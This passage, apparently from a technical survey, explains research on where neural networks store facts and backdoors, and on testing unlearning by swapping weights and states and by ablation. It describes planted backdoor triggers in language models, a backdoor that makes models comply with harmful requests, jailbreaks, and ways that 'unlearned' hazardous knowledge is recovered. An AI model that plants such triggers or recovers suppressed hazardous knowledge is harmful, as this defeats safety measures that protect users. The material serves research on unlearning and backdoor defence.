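The expression in square brackets is the score of token $v$, and $\arg\max$ picks the token with the highest score. The boundary is the earliest layer for which the swap works at that layer and every later one. If the swap works at layer 3 and layers 5 to 8 of an eight-layer model but fails at layer 4, the boundary is layer 5. Kim and colleagues treat an isolated success, like the one at layer 3, as noise.

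The measured boundary varied widely across the tokens that the reference model could not predict by itself. One likely reason is that some tokens require more computation than others. For example, one TOFU question asks for the name of a geology author born in Karachi on 30 June 1975, and the answer is Hina Ameen. To produce "Hina", the model has to combine the profession, the city and the date. Once "Hina" is in the text, the model only has to link that first name to the surname "Ameen", which it may do several layers earlier.

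### Unlearning at the boundary

Developers who want to unlearn something usually have no reference model, so TULIP, the method of Kim and colleagues, estimates the boundary from the full model alone. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer directly to an intermediate state, skipping the layers in between. The estimated boundary is the earliest layer where the correct token ranks first and remains first in all later layers. The logit lens identified the true boundary better than two newer lenses that need training.

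When the model had to forget ten authors, applying TULIP's cosine loss at the estimated boundary scored 0.89 on the p-value measure of forgetting. RMU scored 0.14, NPO scored 0.24, and LUNAR, which redirects forget-set states toward those that precede a refusal, scored 0.54. TULIP kept the model's general ability at 0.94, the same as the reference model's. When asked about the geology author, the TULIP model gave the same wrong answer as the reference model, "Anaya Jehangir".

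Two further tests support the choice of layer. When Kim and colleagues applied the same loss at a single layer for all inputs, even the best layer did worse than TULIP. Moving the loss a few layers before or after each input's estimated boundary also weakened forgetting. Using each input's own boundary also helped other methods, raising NPO's score from 0.39 to 0.55 and RMU's from 0.09 to 0.39 in single runs.

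However, TULIP scored lower than LUNAR, 0.16 to 0.37, on a three-billion-weight Llama model with 20 authors to forget. On hazardous biology questions, TULIP lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 64.7% to 37.0%. The other methods in the comparison lowered it less, but 37.0% is still well above the 25% expected from guessing. Rounding the weights of the unlearned Llama-3.1-8B to four bits cut its forgetting score from 0.89 to 0.30. Rounding can't teach a model new facts, so some of the information may have survived the unlearning.

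Even where TULIP works well, it doesn't show that the boundary layer holds the fact, because training may change every layer up to the boundary. Kim and colleagues suggest that interventions at earlier layers fail because later layers can still recover the answer. If so, the information is already in the earlier states, in a form that the output layer cannot yet decode.

Unlearning can also make an answer unreadable to the logit lens without removing it. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained to reply "I don't know" when asked about the genre "historical fiction". The lens indicated complete erasure in several middle layers, but when they patched the same states into the full model, they found that most of the information was still there.

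### Where the fact is, where it can be read, and where the edit acts

Suppose a 32-layer model stores the link between the geology author's details and her name in layer 6, and attention brings the name to the last token at layer 18. An unlearning method then blocks the answer by changing layer 28. The hijacking experiment would find layer 18, and comparing the weights before and after unlearning would find layer 28, but neither would find the stored link in layer 6.

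Swapping weights gives more direct evidence of where a fact is stored than swapping states. A patched state replaces everything the model has computed for that token so far, so a successful patch doesn't show which earlier component supplied the answer. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by leaving the states alone and changing which model's weights processed each token.

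Researchers trained four language models on invented facts about films, such as which two actors starred together. They then ran each original model but switched to the newly trained weights for selected tokens. Switching at the first actor's name and the last token before the answer brought accuracy close to the trained model's. Switching everywhere except those two places left accuracy close to zero. For some models and sentences, switching at one of the two places was enough.

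These models could therefore either add a new fact to the state while processing the actor's name or look it up just before answering. The second route required MLPs in the final layers that had learned the particular facts, but the attention only needed training on similar sentences. A swap at the last token, as in the hijacking experiment, cannot show which route the model used.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, found a similar gap between weights and activations. They copied either a component's weights or its activations into a base model from a version trained to follow instructions. The weight copying suggested that the ability probably comes from early components. Attention heads in the middle layers seemed to collect signals from those components and pass them on, so they could look important without holding much of the ability themselves. Facts may be organised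 differently from instruction following.

### Restoring the parts of an MLP

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, used swaps to find out what unlearning had changed. They started from a common account of the MLP as a memory. Each MLP has a set of value vectors $v_i$, which are weights that encode pieces of knowledge, and for every input it calculates a coefficient $m_i$ that sets how strongly each vector contributes:

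$$\text{MLP output}=\sum_i m_i v_i$$

Unlearning could change the value vectors, the coefficients, or what attention delivers to the MLP. To compare these, Hong and colleagues used gradient difference and direct preference optimization (DPO) to make Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B each forget ten well-known subjects from the ConceptVectors benchmark, such as Harry Potter and the Olympic Games. They then restored the original value vectors, coefficients or attention outputs in five neighbouring layers at a time.

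Their measure, the Knowledge Recovery Score (KRS), compares the scores $z$ that the models give to possible next tokens, averaged over 30 generated tokens for each of ten questions:

$$\text{KRS}=1-\frac{\text{MSE}(z_{\text{restored}},\,z_{\text{full}})}{\text{MSE}(z_{\text{unlearned}},\,z_{\text{full}})}$$

MSE (mean squared error) is the average squared difference between two sets of scores. A KRS of 1 means the scores after the swap match the full model's, and a KRS of 0 means the swap brought them no closer.

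Restoring the value vectors had almost no effect, with a KRS below 0.001 in every layer. Restoring the coefficients in the last two or three layers raised the KRS to 0.8 or more. Attention outputs also seemed to matter, with scores above 0.3, but mostly because they changed the coefficients in later layers. When Hong and colleagues kept those coefficients at their unlearned values, restoring attention gave a KRS of at most about 0.08 for Llama and 0.2 for OLMo. Restoring attention and coefficients together raised the KRS above 0.9 in both models.

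Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning left the knowledge in the value vectors and changed how the model retrieved it. Restoring the value vectors recovered nothing, but this is weak evidence for their conclusion, because a vector with a low coefficient contributes little whatever it contains. Suppose a value vector adds 10 points to the score of "Hogwarts" when its coefficient is 1. With a coefficient of 0.9, it adds 9 points. If unlearning cuts the coefficient to 0.1 and the vector's strength from 10 to 5, the contribution falls to 0.5. Restoring only the vector raises the contribution to just 1, even though unlearning had halved the vector's strength.

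The recovery from restoring the coefficients is better evidence because the model still used the unlearned value vectors. In the example, restoring only the coefficient would give 4.5 points, half the original contribution. The high KRS suggests that the real vectors lost much less than half.

The result also doesn't show that the changed weights are in the last layers. Coefficients are activations, so they depend on the MLP's own weights and on the state that reaches it. A change in layer 10 could alter the coefficients in layer 31 even if the weights in layer 31 stayed the same. Restoring those coefficients would then recover the answer, even though the edit was in layer 10. The last layers also have the most direct influence on the token scores, which the KRS measures.

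### Restoring whole layers

A more direct way to find where a model was edited is to swap the weights of whole layers. In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) did this with three unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B, made with RMU, ELM and SimNPO. Counting layers from 1, RMU had changed weights only in layers 6 to 8 and ELM only in layers 5 to 8, while SimNPO had trained the whole network. The original model answered 65.0% of the hazardous biology questions correctly.

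Sharma and Trivedi put an original layer back into an unlearned model to test whether suppressing the answers depends on the edit in that layer. They also put unlearned layers into the original model to test whether those layers are enough to suppress the answers. The table gives the accuracy on hazardous biology after each swap.

| Model tested | RMU | ELM | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model | 30% | 24% | 46% |
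| Unlearned model with original layers restored | 63% (layer 6 alone) | 64% (layers 7 and 8) | 55% (best single layer), 62–64% (eight layers, starting anywhere from 6 to 11) |
| Original model with unlearned layers inserted | 64–66% (any one edited layer), 30% (layers 6 to 8) | 62–65% (any one edited layer), 24% (layers 6 to 8) | 57% (the most effective eight layers) |

For RMU, restoring the original layer 6 or layer 7 alone undid nearly all the suppression, and restoring layer 8 undid about half of it. Inserting any single edited layer into the original model did not noticeably harm it, so the edits work together. ELM's edit is similarly narrow, although the reported recoveries restored two layers at once. SimNPO's edit extends over roughly eight to ten layers, and inserting the most effective group of eight into the original model reproduced less than half of the edit's effect.

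RMU and ELM make narrow edits because their developers chose which layers to change. The SimNPO result is more informative about where training makes changes when it can alter any layer.

Sharma and Trivedi also used activation stitching, which replaces the states of all tokens at a chosen layer, including those the model generates. This is equivalent to running one model's layers up to that point and the other's after it. When they stitched the original model's states into the RMU model at layer 6, accuracy returned to about its original level, although two edited layers still ran afterwards.

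The stitched model's correct answers may have come from the original model rather than from knowledge the RMU model had kept. To check, Sharma and Trivedi gave the original model the same questions with the answer options in a different order, then stitched its states into the RMU model. The stitched model chose the letter that was right for the reordered options 60.6% of the time and the letter that was right for its own question only 12.6% of the time, so the answer had come from the original model's states. This transfer is useful in the hijacking experiment, which tests whether a state contains the answer, but it means that stitching can't prove an unlearned model still has the knowledge. Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by patching the unlearned model's states into the full model.

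A test that uses only the unlearned model gives better evidence that some knowledge survived. Sharma and Trivedi subtracted the model's average state on general questions from its average state on hazardous biology questions, then removed the resulting direction at one layer. Accuracy on the hazardous questions rose from 31.0% to 48.9% for RMU and from 24.1% to 39.4% for ELM, with no loss on general questions. Random changes of the same size had no such effect.

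All three methods started from the same model and targeted the same kind of knowledge, but they edited different ranges of layers. The difference must therefore come from the methods, not from how the original model stored the knowledge. SimNPO edited a wider range than the others even though it suppressed less. Mapping only the changed weights would have given three different locations for the same knowledge.

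## Whether the located parts really store the behaviour

Unlearning methods can suppress the same knowledge by editing different layers, so a claim that certain neurons, heads or layers store a behaviour needs a separate test. Editing those parts should remove the behaviour without harming unrelated abilities, and editing the same number of other parts should not remove it.

Write $D(P)$ for the loss of the target behaviour after an experimenter edits a set of parts $P$, and $U(P)$ for the loss of unrelated abilities. If $Q$ is a random set of the same size, the claim requires

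$$D(P)\ \text{large},\qquad D(Q)\approx 0,\qquad U(P)\approx 0$$

Suppose a method names 40 filters as carriers of the yellow-square backdoor, and silencing them lowers the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 5% and accuracy by one point. If silencing 40 random filters lowers the ASR to 10%, the backdoor is fragile and the named filters matter little more to it than others do. If silencing the random filters leaves the ASR at 98%, the backdoor depends on the named filters in particular. The random filters should come from the same layers as the named ones, because some layers are more sensitive to damage than others.

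The type of edit also matters. Damaging a part with zeros or noise tests whether the network needs that part to produce the behaviour. Training a part tests only whether some change there can stop the behaviour, and such a change may work by blocking a signal from another part.

A 2023 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, proposed using unlearning to benchmark interpretability methods, which try to explain what happens inside a model. The experimenter removes the parts of the model that a method identifies as responsible for a task, then measures how much worse the model does on that task and how well it still does on others. This is useful because researchers rarely know the right answer to check their methods against.

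### Damaging a single vector

The clearest evidence that the located parts store the behaviour comes from ConceptVectors, a benchmark of MLP value vectors that each express a recognisable concept. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*. Multiplying a value vector by the weights of the output layer gives a score for every token, and for one vector the highest-scoring tokens include "Harry", "Hog" and "wand".

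Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B each have 352,256 value vectors. Hong, Yu and colleagues discarded 30% of them with a simple score, had GPT-4 rate how clearly the top tokens of the rest expressed one concept, and checked the best candidates by hand. This left 130 vectors in Llama and 245 in OLMo. They then added random noise to each vector and asked the model about that vector's concept and five others. They kept the vector only if the answers about its concept changed substantially and the other answers stayed similar. About 19% of the Llama candidates and 27% of the OLMo candidates failed this test, although their top tokens had looked convincing. The final benchmark has 285 vectors.

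The table shows how several methods changed Llama. BLEU measures how closely the wording of an answer matches the original model's answer, and 1 means identical. The cosine compares the direction of the concept vector before and after the change. MEMIT edits MLP weights in four layers, and Needle adds noise only to the concept vector.

| Method | Cosine with the original vector | BLEU, questions about the concept | BLEU, unrelated questions |
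|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.999 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| NPO with a KL penalty | 0.999 | 0.195 | 0.298 |
| RMU | 0.999 | 0.157 | 0.204 |
| MEMIT | 0.964 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Needle | 0.194 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

Needle changed the answers about the concept but left unrelated answers almost intact, while damaging a random concept vector left the target score close to 1. Standard unlearning changed the target answers more, but it changed the unrelated ones nearly as much and did not change the concept vector's direction. Even NPO training restricted to the MLP layers did not change that direction. These results are more direct evidence than the earlier restoration experiments that unlearning leaves value vectors intact.

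The spared vectors also remained usable. Hong, Yu and colleagues tested ten concepts with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's training. Unlearning by gradient difference had lowered the concept vector's average coefficient from 2.50 to 2.14, but one automated jailbreak raised it to 3.51. When they damaged the vector instead, they could keep the score for answers about the target concept at 0.05 or less under jailbreaks, while unrelated answers scored 0.7 to 0.8. These ten concepts were favourable cases, chosen because their vectors held an unusually large share of the knowledge.

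Needle's target score of 0.532 over the whole test set suggests that much of a typical concept lies outside the located vector. Hong, Yu and colleagues had kept only vectors that passed a noise test on the same kind of questions, so Needle's noise was bound to work fairly well in the evaluation. The benchmark shows that some concepts depend heavily on one vector, but finding 285 such vectors among some 700,000 candidates is weak evidence of how common this is.

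### Choosing which weights to train

Causal tracing locates a fact at the layers where restoring the original states brings the fact back. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work better at those layers. Once they accounted for which layer they were editing, the tracing results explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in how well edits worked. Knowing that one fact traces to layer 6 and another to layer 12 is therefore almost no help in deciding where to edit each of them. Tracing results did not predict the success of edits any better when they edited five layers at once.

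This is strong evidence against using causal tracing to choose where to edit, but weaker evidence against the idea that facts are stored in specific places, because both tracing and editing can succeed at a layer that passes the fact along without storing it.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that tracing effects on the output is a poor guide, because it favours the parts that extract a fact and format the answer and misses the MLPs that look the fact up. To find where the model looks up an athlete's sport, they trained probes (simple classifiers that read internal states) to name the sport after each layer. They identified the lookup layers as those where the probes' accuracy rose steeply.

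They then trained Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. In one version, only the lookup MLPs could change. In others, the same number of weights could change, chosen either by causal tracing or at random. They also tried a version in which the whole model could change.

When the questions became multiple-choice, the models edited in the lookup layers chose the new sport more often than any others, by over 40 percentage points. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining brought back as much as 63% of the forgotten facts after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Probes showed that early layers still represented the original sport almost perfectly after the tracing-based edits.

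Because the controls were the same size, this is good evidence that the choice of weights can matter. The probe result is the least independent part of that evidence, since probes were also used to choose the layers. The advantage also depended on the task. When Guo and colleagues reassigned every athlete in a sport to golf, most choices of weights did about equally well. This may be because a single rule, such as "answer golf instead of basketball", can work at many points in a network, whereas changing 64 athletes separately requires access to the individual facts.

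### Masks that could have been random

SalUn, a popular unlearning method for image models, trains only the most salient weights, which are those with the largest loss gradients on the forget set. It trains them using random wrong labels for the pictures to be forgotten, while preserving correct answers on the rest. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) examine whether the choice of weights matters.

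In one experiment, researchers trained a ResNet-18 to forget one CIFAR category at a time. Training could change the half of the weights with the highest saliency, a random half, or all of them. The loss, the learning rate and the number of training passes were the same in all three conditions.

In all three conditions, the CIFAR-10 networks completely stopped recognising the category. To test whether they still held information about it, Habbati and colleagues averaged the networks' late internal states for five pictures from the forgotten category, then checked how often other pictures of it lay closer to that average than to the average of any other category. The rate was 93.2% with the saliency mask, 93.9% with the random mask and 93.6% with no mask, compared with 41.5% for a network retrained without the category. A statistical test confirmed that the differences between the three conditions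 were smaller than five percentage points. The saliency mask therefore fails the comparison with an equal number of randomly chosen weights.

The masks were also hardly specific to the category being forgotten. Habbati and colleagues measured the overlap between masks with the Jaccard index, which is the number of weights two masks share divided by the number that appear in either. Two random halves of a network's weights score about 0.33. SalUn's masks for different CIFAR-10 categories scored 0.397 on average, and a category's mask overlapped almost as much (0.395) with a mask computed from the retained pictures.

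Habbati and colleagues attribute the result to where the gradients are concentrated. Before any masking, about 92% of the squared gradient on CIFAR-10 lay in the last two of the network's four blocks and the final classifier, so every mask acts mainly there. The last block and classifier alone have roughly 83% of the squared gradient, but they also have roughly 75% of the weights, so most of a random mask will fall there too. The gradient on retained pictures was just as concentrated, at about 95%, so we can learn little about the forgotten category from this pattern.

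They tested their explanation by freezing the last block and the classifier, which left only a quarter of the weights free to change. Accuracy on the forgotten category still fell to between 0 and 4%, so forgetting at the output does not depend on changing the late layers. The location of the edit did affect how much information about the category remained inside the network. On CIFAR-100, the forgotten category could be recovered from the average of five pictures 59.0% of the time after edits to the early layers, and 25.5% of the time after SalUn.

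This is a lenient control, because a random half of the network contains about half of the salient weights. A random 10% mask contains only a tenth of them, yet in a smaller test on three CIFAR-10 categories, random and salient masks of that size still gave similar results. The experiments cover one small architecture and whole categories, so they don't contradict Guo and colleagues' results on individual facts. They show that training can stop a behaviour by changing weights almost anywhere in a network. A map of where training changed the network, like the Neuron Weight Change scores for backdoors, therefore needs support from a measurement that doesn't depend on the training.

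### Parts with a backup

A part can fail the test and still contribute to the behaviour. In self-repair, other parts of the network take over from an ablated one during the same run, without further training. Suppose two filters each detect the yellow square and either is enough to produce "airplane". Silencing one leaves the ASR at 100%, so an experimenter who tests filters one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither contributes.

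Ablating many parts together helps. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, developed a method called COAR that ablates random groups of components and works out the contribution of each. For a ResNet-18 with 2,306 filters, they silenced a random 10% of the filters, recorded the network's output on a picture, and repeated this 50,000 times with new random groups. They then fitted

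$$f(x,C')\approx b+\sum_{i\notin C'}w_i$$

where $C'$ is the silenced group, $f$ is the margin of the correct label over its strongest rival, and $b$ is a constant. The score $w_i$ estimates how much filter $i$ adds to the margin.

The same calculation applies to the attacker's label. If the two square detectors give "airplane" a lead of 10 points, and either can supply all of it, silencing one at a time gives each a score of 0. In COAR's random groups, each detector matters only when the other is also silent. This happens about 10% of the time, so each gets a score of about 1, which is enough to flag them. But the scores add up to a predicted loss of 2 points from silencing both, and the true loss is 10. Silencing half the filters each time would give scores of 5 and the right total, though a network with that much damage may no longer behave normally.

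In all three image setups that Shah and colleagues tried, COAR predicted the effects of new ablations better than testing components one at a time did. They used its scores to choose which components to ablate for five kinds of edit, including forgetting a category and localising a backdoor. These edits involve no training, which can block a behaviour through changes elsewhere in the network. However, Shah and colleagues warn that the scores predict how the network responds to the unusual activations that ablation causes.

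### Backdoors that use ordinary parts

A component can also be necessary for a backdoor without belonging to it. The developers of Gaperon, a family of English-French language models, planted harmless backdoors in the models during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) asked whether these triggers use attention heads of their own.

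They found the trigger heads by activation patching. They gave a model a text with a fake Latin phrase, replaced one head's output with its average output for the real trigger, and measured how much more probable the French or German continuation became. They found the language heads in a similar way but without a trigger, by patching from texts in the target language into English texts. They then compared the top ten heads of each kind.

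The ten heads identified for a trigger and the ten for its language had three to six in common, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.18 to 0.43, across models of one, eight and 24 billion weights. Chance would give an index below 0.01. Many of the language heads also responded to Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, so the backdoors did not create those heads. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over existing language machinery.

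They then ablated the shared heads and compared the damage with that from ablating the same number of random heads. For German, ablating the shared heads did more damage, both with the trigger and in ordinary text. An auditor who removed them to disable the backdoor would therefore also harm the model's ordinary German. For French, ablating them made almost no difference in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that extensive French training gave these models redundant pathways, which would be a case of self-repair.

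The mechanism is not redundant at every level. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, found that the French trigger's signal in the eight-billion-parameter model passes through a single position, the last token of the trigger. Corrupting the state at that position stopped the language switch, whichever layer they tried. But the state also contains much besides the trigger, so corrupting it can harm normal abilities too.

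In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for smaller targets, training sparse autoencoders to split the model's activations into features. At layer 15, some features of the attention output, the MLP output and the accumulated state each identified the trigger almost perfectly. Ablating the attention or MLP features rarely stopped the language switch, so a feature that reliably identifies the trigger may not control the behaviour. Ablating features of the accumulated state cut the rate of French continuations from 82% to 3%, and of German ones from 92% to zero. In the final layer, ablating the features most associated with French left the backdoor working.

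In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make a more optimistic claim, reporting that ablating about 3% of attention heads lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by over 90%. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with backdoors that changed a news label, produced a fixed refusal, or made the model comply with harmful requests. To rank the heads, they recorded each head's average output on triggered inputs, inserted it into runs on clean inputs, and measured how much more likely the backdoor's response became.

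The claim does not hold for the fixed-refusal backdoor, because ablating the named heads neither removes it nor preserves the models' other abilities. According to *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a reproduction on LessWrong, Yu and colleagues reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 91% for Qwen and 70% for Llama after ablating 32 heads. The reproduction obtained 74% and 65% on new questions. However, the ASR counted only the exact refusal sentence, and Llama had often switched to variants such as "We are sorry". With every refusal counted, the backdoor still worked about 99% of the time. Ablating heads also made the models worse on clean inputs, starting with only two heads for Qwen.

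The choice of measure can change where the behaviour appears to be stored. Yu and colleagues also combined the average outputs of the top heads into a vector and subtracted it from the state at one layer. In the reproduction, layer 20 of Llama was the best place to subtract it as measured by attack success rate (ASR), but subtracting it at layer 11 restored about ten times as many useful answers.

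The number of heads a backdoor needs probably varies as well. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling the selective attention of single heads in critical layers lowered the attack success rate by 38 to 60%. However, that study used different backdoors and a different form of ablation.

### What "stored in" can mean

Suppose the image classifier already had a filter for yellow corners, which it used to recognise yellow trucks, and training on the doctored pictures only strengthened a connection from that filter to "airplane". Silencing the filter would stop the backdoor but also harm truck recognition.

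If a behaviour is "stored in" every part it needs, the backdoor is stored in the filter, but also in the first layer, which passes on the pixels, and in the final layer, which produces every label. This definition hardly narrows down the location. A stricter one counts only what the network learned from the forget set. A reference model would still have the filter but would lack the strengthened connection, so by this definition the backdoor would be in the connection.

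The stricter meaning fits the Gaperon results better. The models would presumably have heads for French and German even without the poisoned texts. Those texts more likely added a way of recognising the Latin phrase and a link from it to the language heads. Lasnier and colleagues found that the trigger's representation forms within the first 7.5 to 25% of the layers, well before most of the language heads. A defender who looks for the heads that matter most to the output will therefore tend to find the language heads that the backdoor reuses.

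The stricter meaning is harder to apply because training on the forget set shifts many weights slightly, and most of these shifts may have nothing to do with the behaviour. Convincing evidence that a part stores the behaviour has to show both that this training changed the part and that the behaviour requires it. Moving the part's weights into a related model without the behaviour would test this more directly than swapping states as in the hijacking experiment.

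Even then, whether a part stores a behaviour may be a matter of degree. Hong, Yu and colleagues note that one concept vector may hold only part of a concept and may also encode others. Removing a shared part like the yellow-corner filter also harms truck recognition. This shows that the network used the filter to recognise yellow trucks too, which counts against saying that the filter stores only the backdoor.

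## What depends on a removed concept or backdoor

Researchers can look for behaviours that share parts of a network, such as the yellow-square backdoor and the recognition of yellow trucks, by removing one behaviour and measuring what happens to another. They don't need to locate the shared parts first.

Almost any change to a network does some harm, so they also need a control removal, which is a change of the same kind and size that leaves X alone. If $S_Y$ is the network's score on behaviour Y, then

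$$\text{effect of X on Y}=S_Y(\text{after the control removal})-S_Y(\text{after removing X})$$

Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of yellow trucks. Unlearning the backdoor lowers this to 85%, while a control, the same number of training steps on ordinary pictures, lowers it to 93%. The effect of unlearning the backdoor is the 8-point difference between these two results. If the control had also ended at 85%, the experiment would give no reason to think that recognising yellow trucks depends on the backdoor.

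Even a large effect doesn't show that recognising trucks requires the backdoor, because the two may only share parts in the full model. A comparison with a reference model can help reveal whether they do.

### Amnesic probing

A model may not use a property even when a probe can read that property from the model's internal states. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses such properties. BERT is a language model that predicts a word from the words on both sides of it.

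The researchers collected BERT's final internal states for 100,000 words labelled with a grammatical property, such as part of speech. They used iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to remove the directions that revealed the property, then passed the altered states to the output layer and counted how often it still chose the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The unaltered model was right 94% of the time because the word itself was visible in the input.

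| Property | Accuracy of a probe | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (41 types) | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech (45 types) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (19 types) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
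| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe identified whether a word started a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Yet removing this information did not hurt performance. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between the probe's accuracy and the property's importance was only about 0.09. Six properties are too few to exclude a moderate correlation, but the phrase results clearly show that a model can encode information without using it at that point. BERT may use the phrase information in earlier layers. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word and removed phrase information from one layer at a time, performance fell most for the middle layers, though only slightly.

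The random control can't show whether INLP removed only the named property, because grammatical labels correlate with other properties, such as a word's position in the sentence. Elazar and colleagues therefore gave the correct labels back as an extra input and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered to 97% for basic part of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so removing the relations had destroyed other information too.

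The errors are further evidence that BERT uses part of speech. When the word was hidden, removing basic part-of-speech information lowered accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, whereas the random control left it at 73%. In one example, the altered model replaced "and" with "rotate". Accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. The difference makes sense because English has few conjunctions and thousands of nouns, so knowing that the missing word is a conjunction leaves few possible answers.

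The result for grammatical relations is much weaker. Removing them meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's internal states, which leaves little information of any kind. With the word hidden, accuracy was 4.67% both after this removal and after the random control.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the tests and compared INLP with LEACE and mean projection, which need fewer projections (41 instead of 779 for grammatical relations). For each label, mean projection removes the direction from the average state of all other words to the average state of words with that label. The table shows word accuracy after each removal, with the matching random control in brackets.

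| Property removed | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Basic part of speech | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With INLP, the random control did more damage than the real removal for two of the three properties. With mean projection and LEACE, the control did almost no damage, but removing the property still lowered accuracy. So BERT seems to use grammatical relations, but removing them lowers accuracy by only 7 to 15 points, far less than the original drop of 87 points. A property that appears unimportant may still matter, because all three methods can leave nonlinear traces that the model could use.

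### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

Instead of a grammatical property, X can be a whole training dataset. The direct way to measure its influence is to train a reference model without it, but a separate training run for every dataset is usually too expensive. Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, replace the retraining with gradient ascent. Their method, UnTrac, unlearns a training dataset $Z$ and measures how much the loss rises on a test set $Z'$:

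$$I(Z,Z')=L_{Z'}(\theta_{\text{after unlearning }Z})-L_{Z'}(\theta_{\text{full}})$$

If $Z'$ contains toxic sentences, a high value means that $Z$ made the model more likely to produce them. UnTrac has no separate control removal, but each dataset serves as a control for the others because the goal is to find the one whose removal raises the loss most.

Unlearning a task might only stop the model from answering in a certain format. Suppose the test asks for the number after 0, and one training task asks for the length of a word. Both answers are digits, so unlearning the word-length task could ruin the model's test answers even if the tasks have nothing else in common. Isonuma and Titov trained a three-billion-weight model on related and unrelated tasks, in both matching and different formats. UnTrac ranked both related tasks above both unrelated ones, as retraining did.

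They then trained a small language model, OPT-125M, on eight collections of text, and retrained it without each collection in turn. UnTrac's estimates correlated with the retraining results at 0.42 for toxic language, 0.74 for gender-biased sentences and 0.31 for false answers. The correlations for TracIn, an older method that uses gradients from several stages of training, were 0.21, 0.08 and 0.59. UnTrac therefore did better on the first two and worse on false answers, though eight collections are a small sample.

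The results also depend heavily on the settings. Isonuma and Titov chose theirs by looking at the toxic-language results, which probably inflates the correlation of 0.42. When they replaced Adam, the optimizer they had chosen, with plain gradient steps, the correlation fell to −0.15. A researcher without retrained models to compare against could not detect this drop.

UnTrac still requires one unlearning run per dataset. A variant, UnTrac-Inv, unlearns the test set once and measures how much the loss rises on every training dataset. The reversal works because one small ascent step on $Z$ at learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $\eta\nabla L_Z$, which changes the loss on $Z'$ by about

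$$\eta\,\nabla L_Z\cdot\nabla L_{Z'}$$

This product is the same whichever dataset one unlearns. The argument holds only for small changes. In practice, UnTrac-Inv did best with large batches and a few passes through the test set, and got worse with more passes. Its correlations were 0.37, 0.81 and 0.58.

Later work applies both directions to diffusion models, which generate images and other media by gradually removing noise. *GUDA* (2026) unlearns groups of training pictures to find which group most influenced a generated picture. It agreed with retraining 72.7% of the time and needed about 1/120 of the training steps. Choosing the group whose pictures looked most similar agreed 66.2% of the time, so unlearning added only 6.5 points. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) works in the opposite direction, like UnTrac-Inv. It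 unlearns a generated item and looks for the training items that the model then handles differently. It also keeps training on the original data to stop gradient ascent from pushing the loss to extreme values.

### Eight backdoors, removed one at a time

An experimenter can also plant several backdoors and see whether removing one affects the others. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues did this in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), with eight backdoors in six language models. Each trigger consists of three rare words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu". Two triggers make the model continue in French or German, and two make it describe something very positive or very negative. Another two make it output "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", and the last two make it write entirely in capitals or entirely in lower-case letters.

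Bouger and colleagues added all eight backdoors to four of the models, two from the Llama family and two from Qwen, in 50 steps of extra training. They added only six to the other two, the Gaperon models with one and eight billion weights, because these already had their French and German backdoors from pretraining. Some of the smaller models learned the letter-case backdoors poorly.

To remove a backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary web text. In 1% of the texts they inserted the trigger after 25 to 50 words and left the original continuation in place, which taught the model to ignore the trigger. The control run was identical except that no text contained a trigger. They then measured the attack success rate (ASR) of every backdoor on 1,000 new texts.

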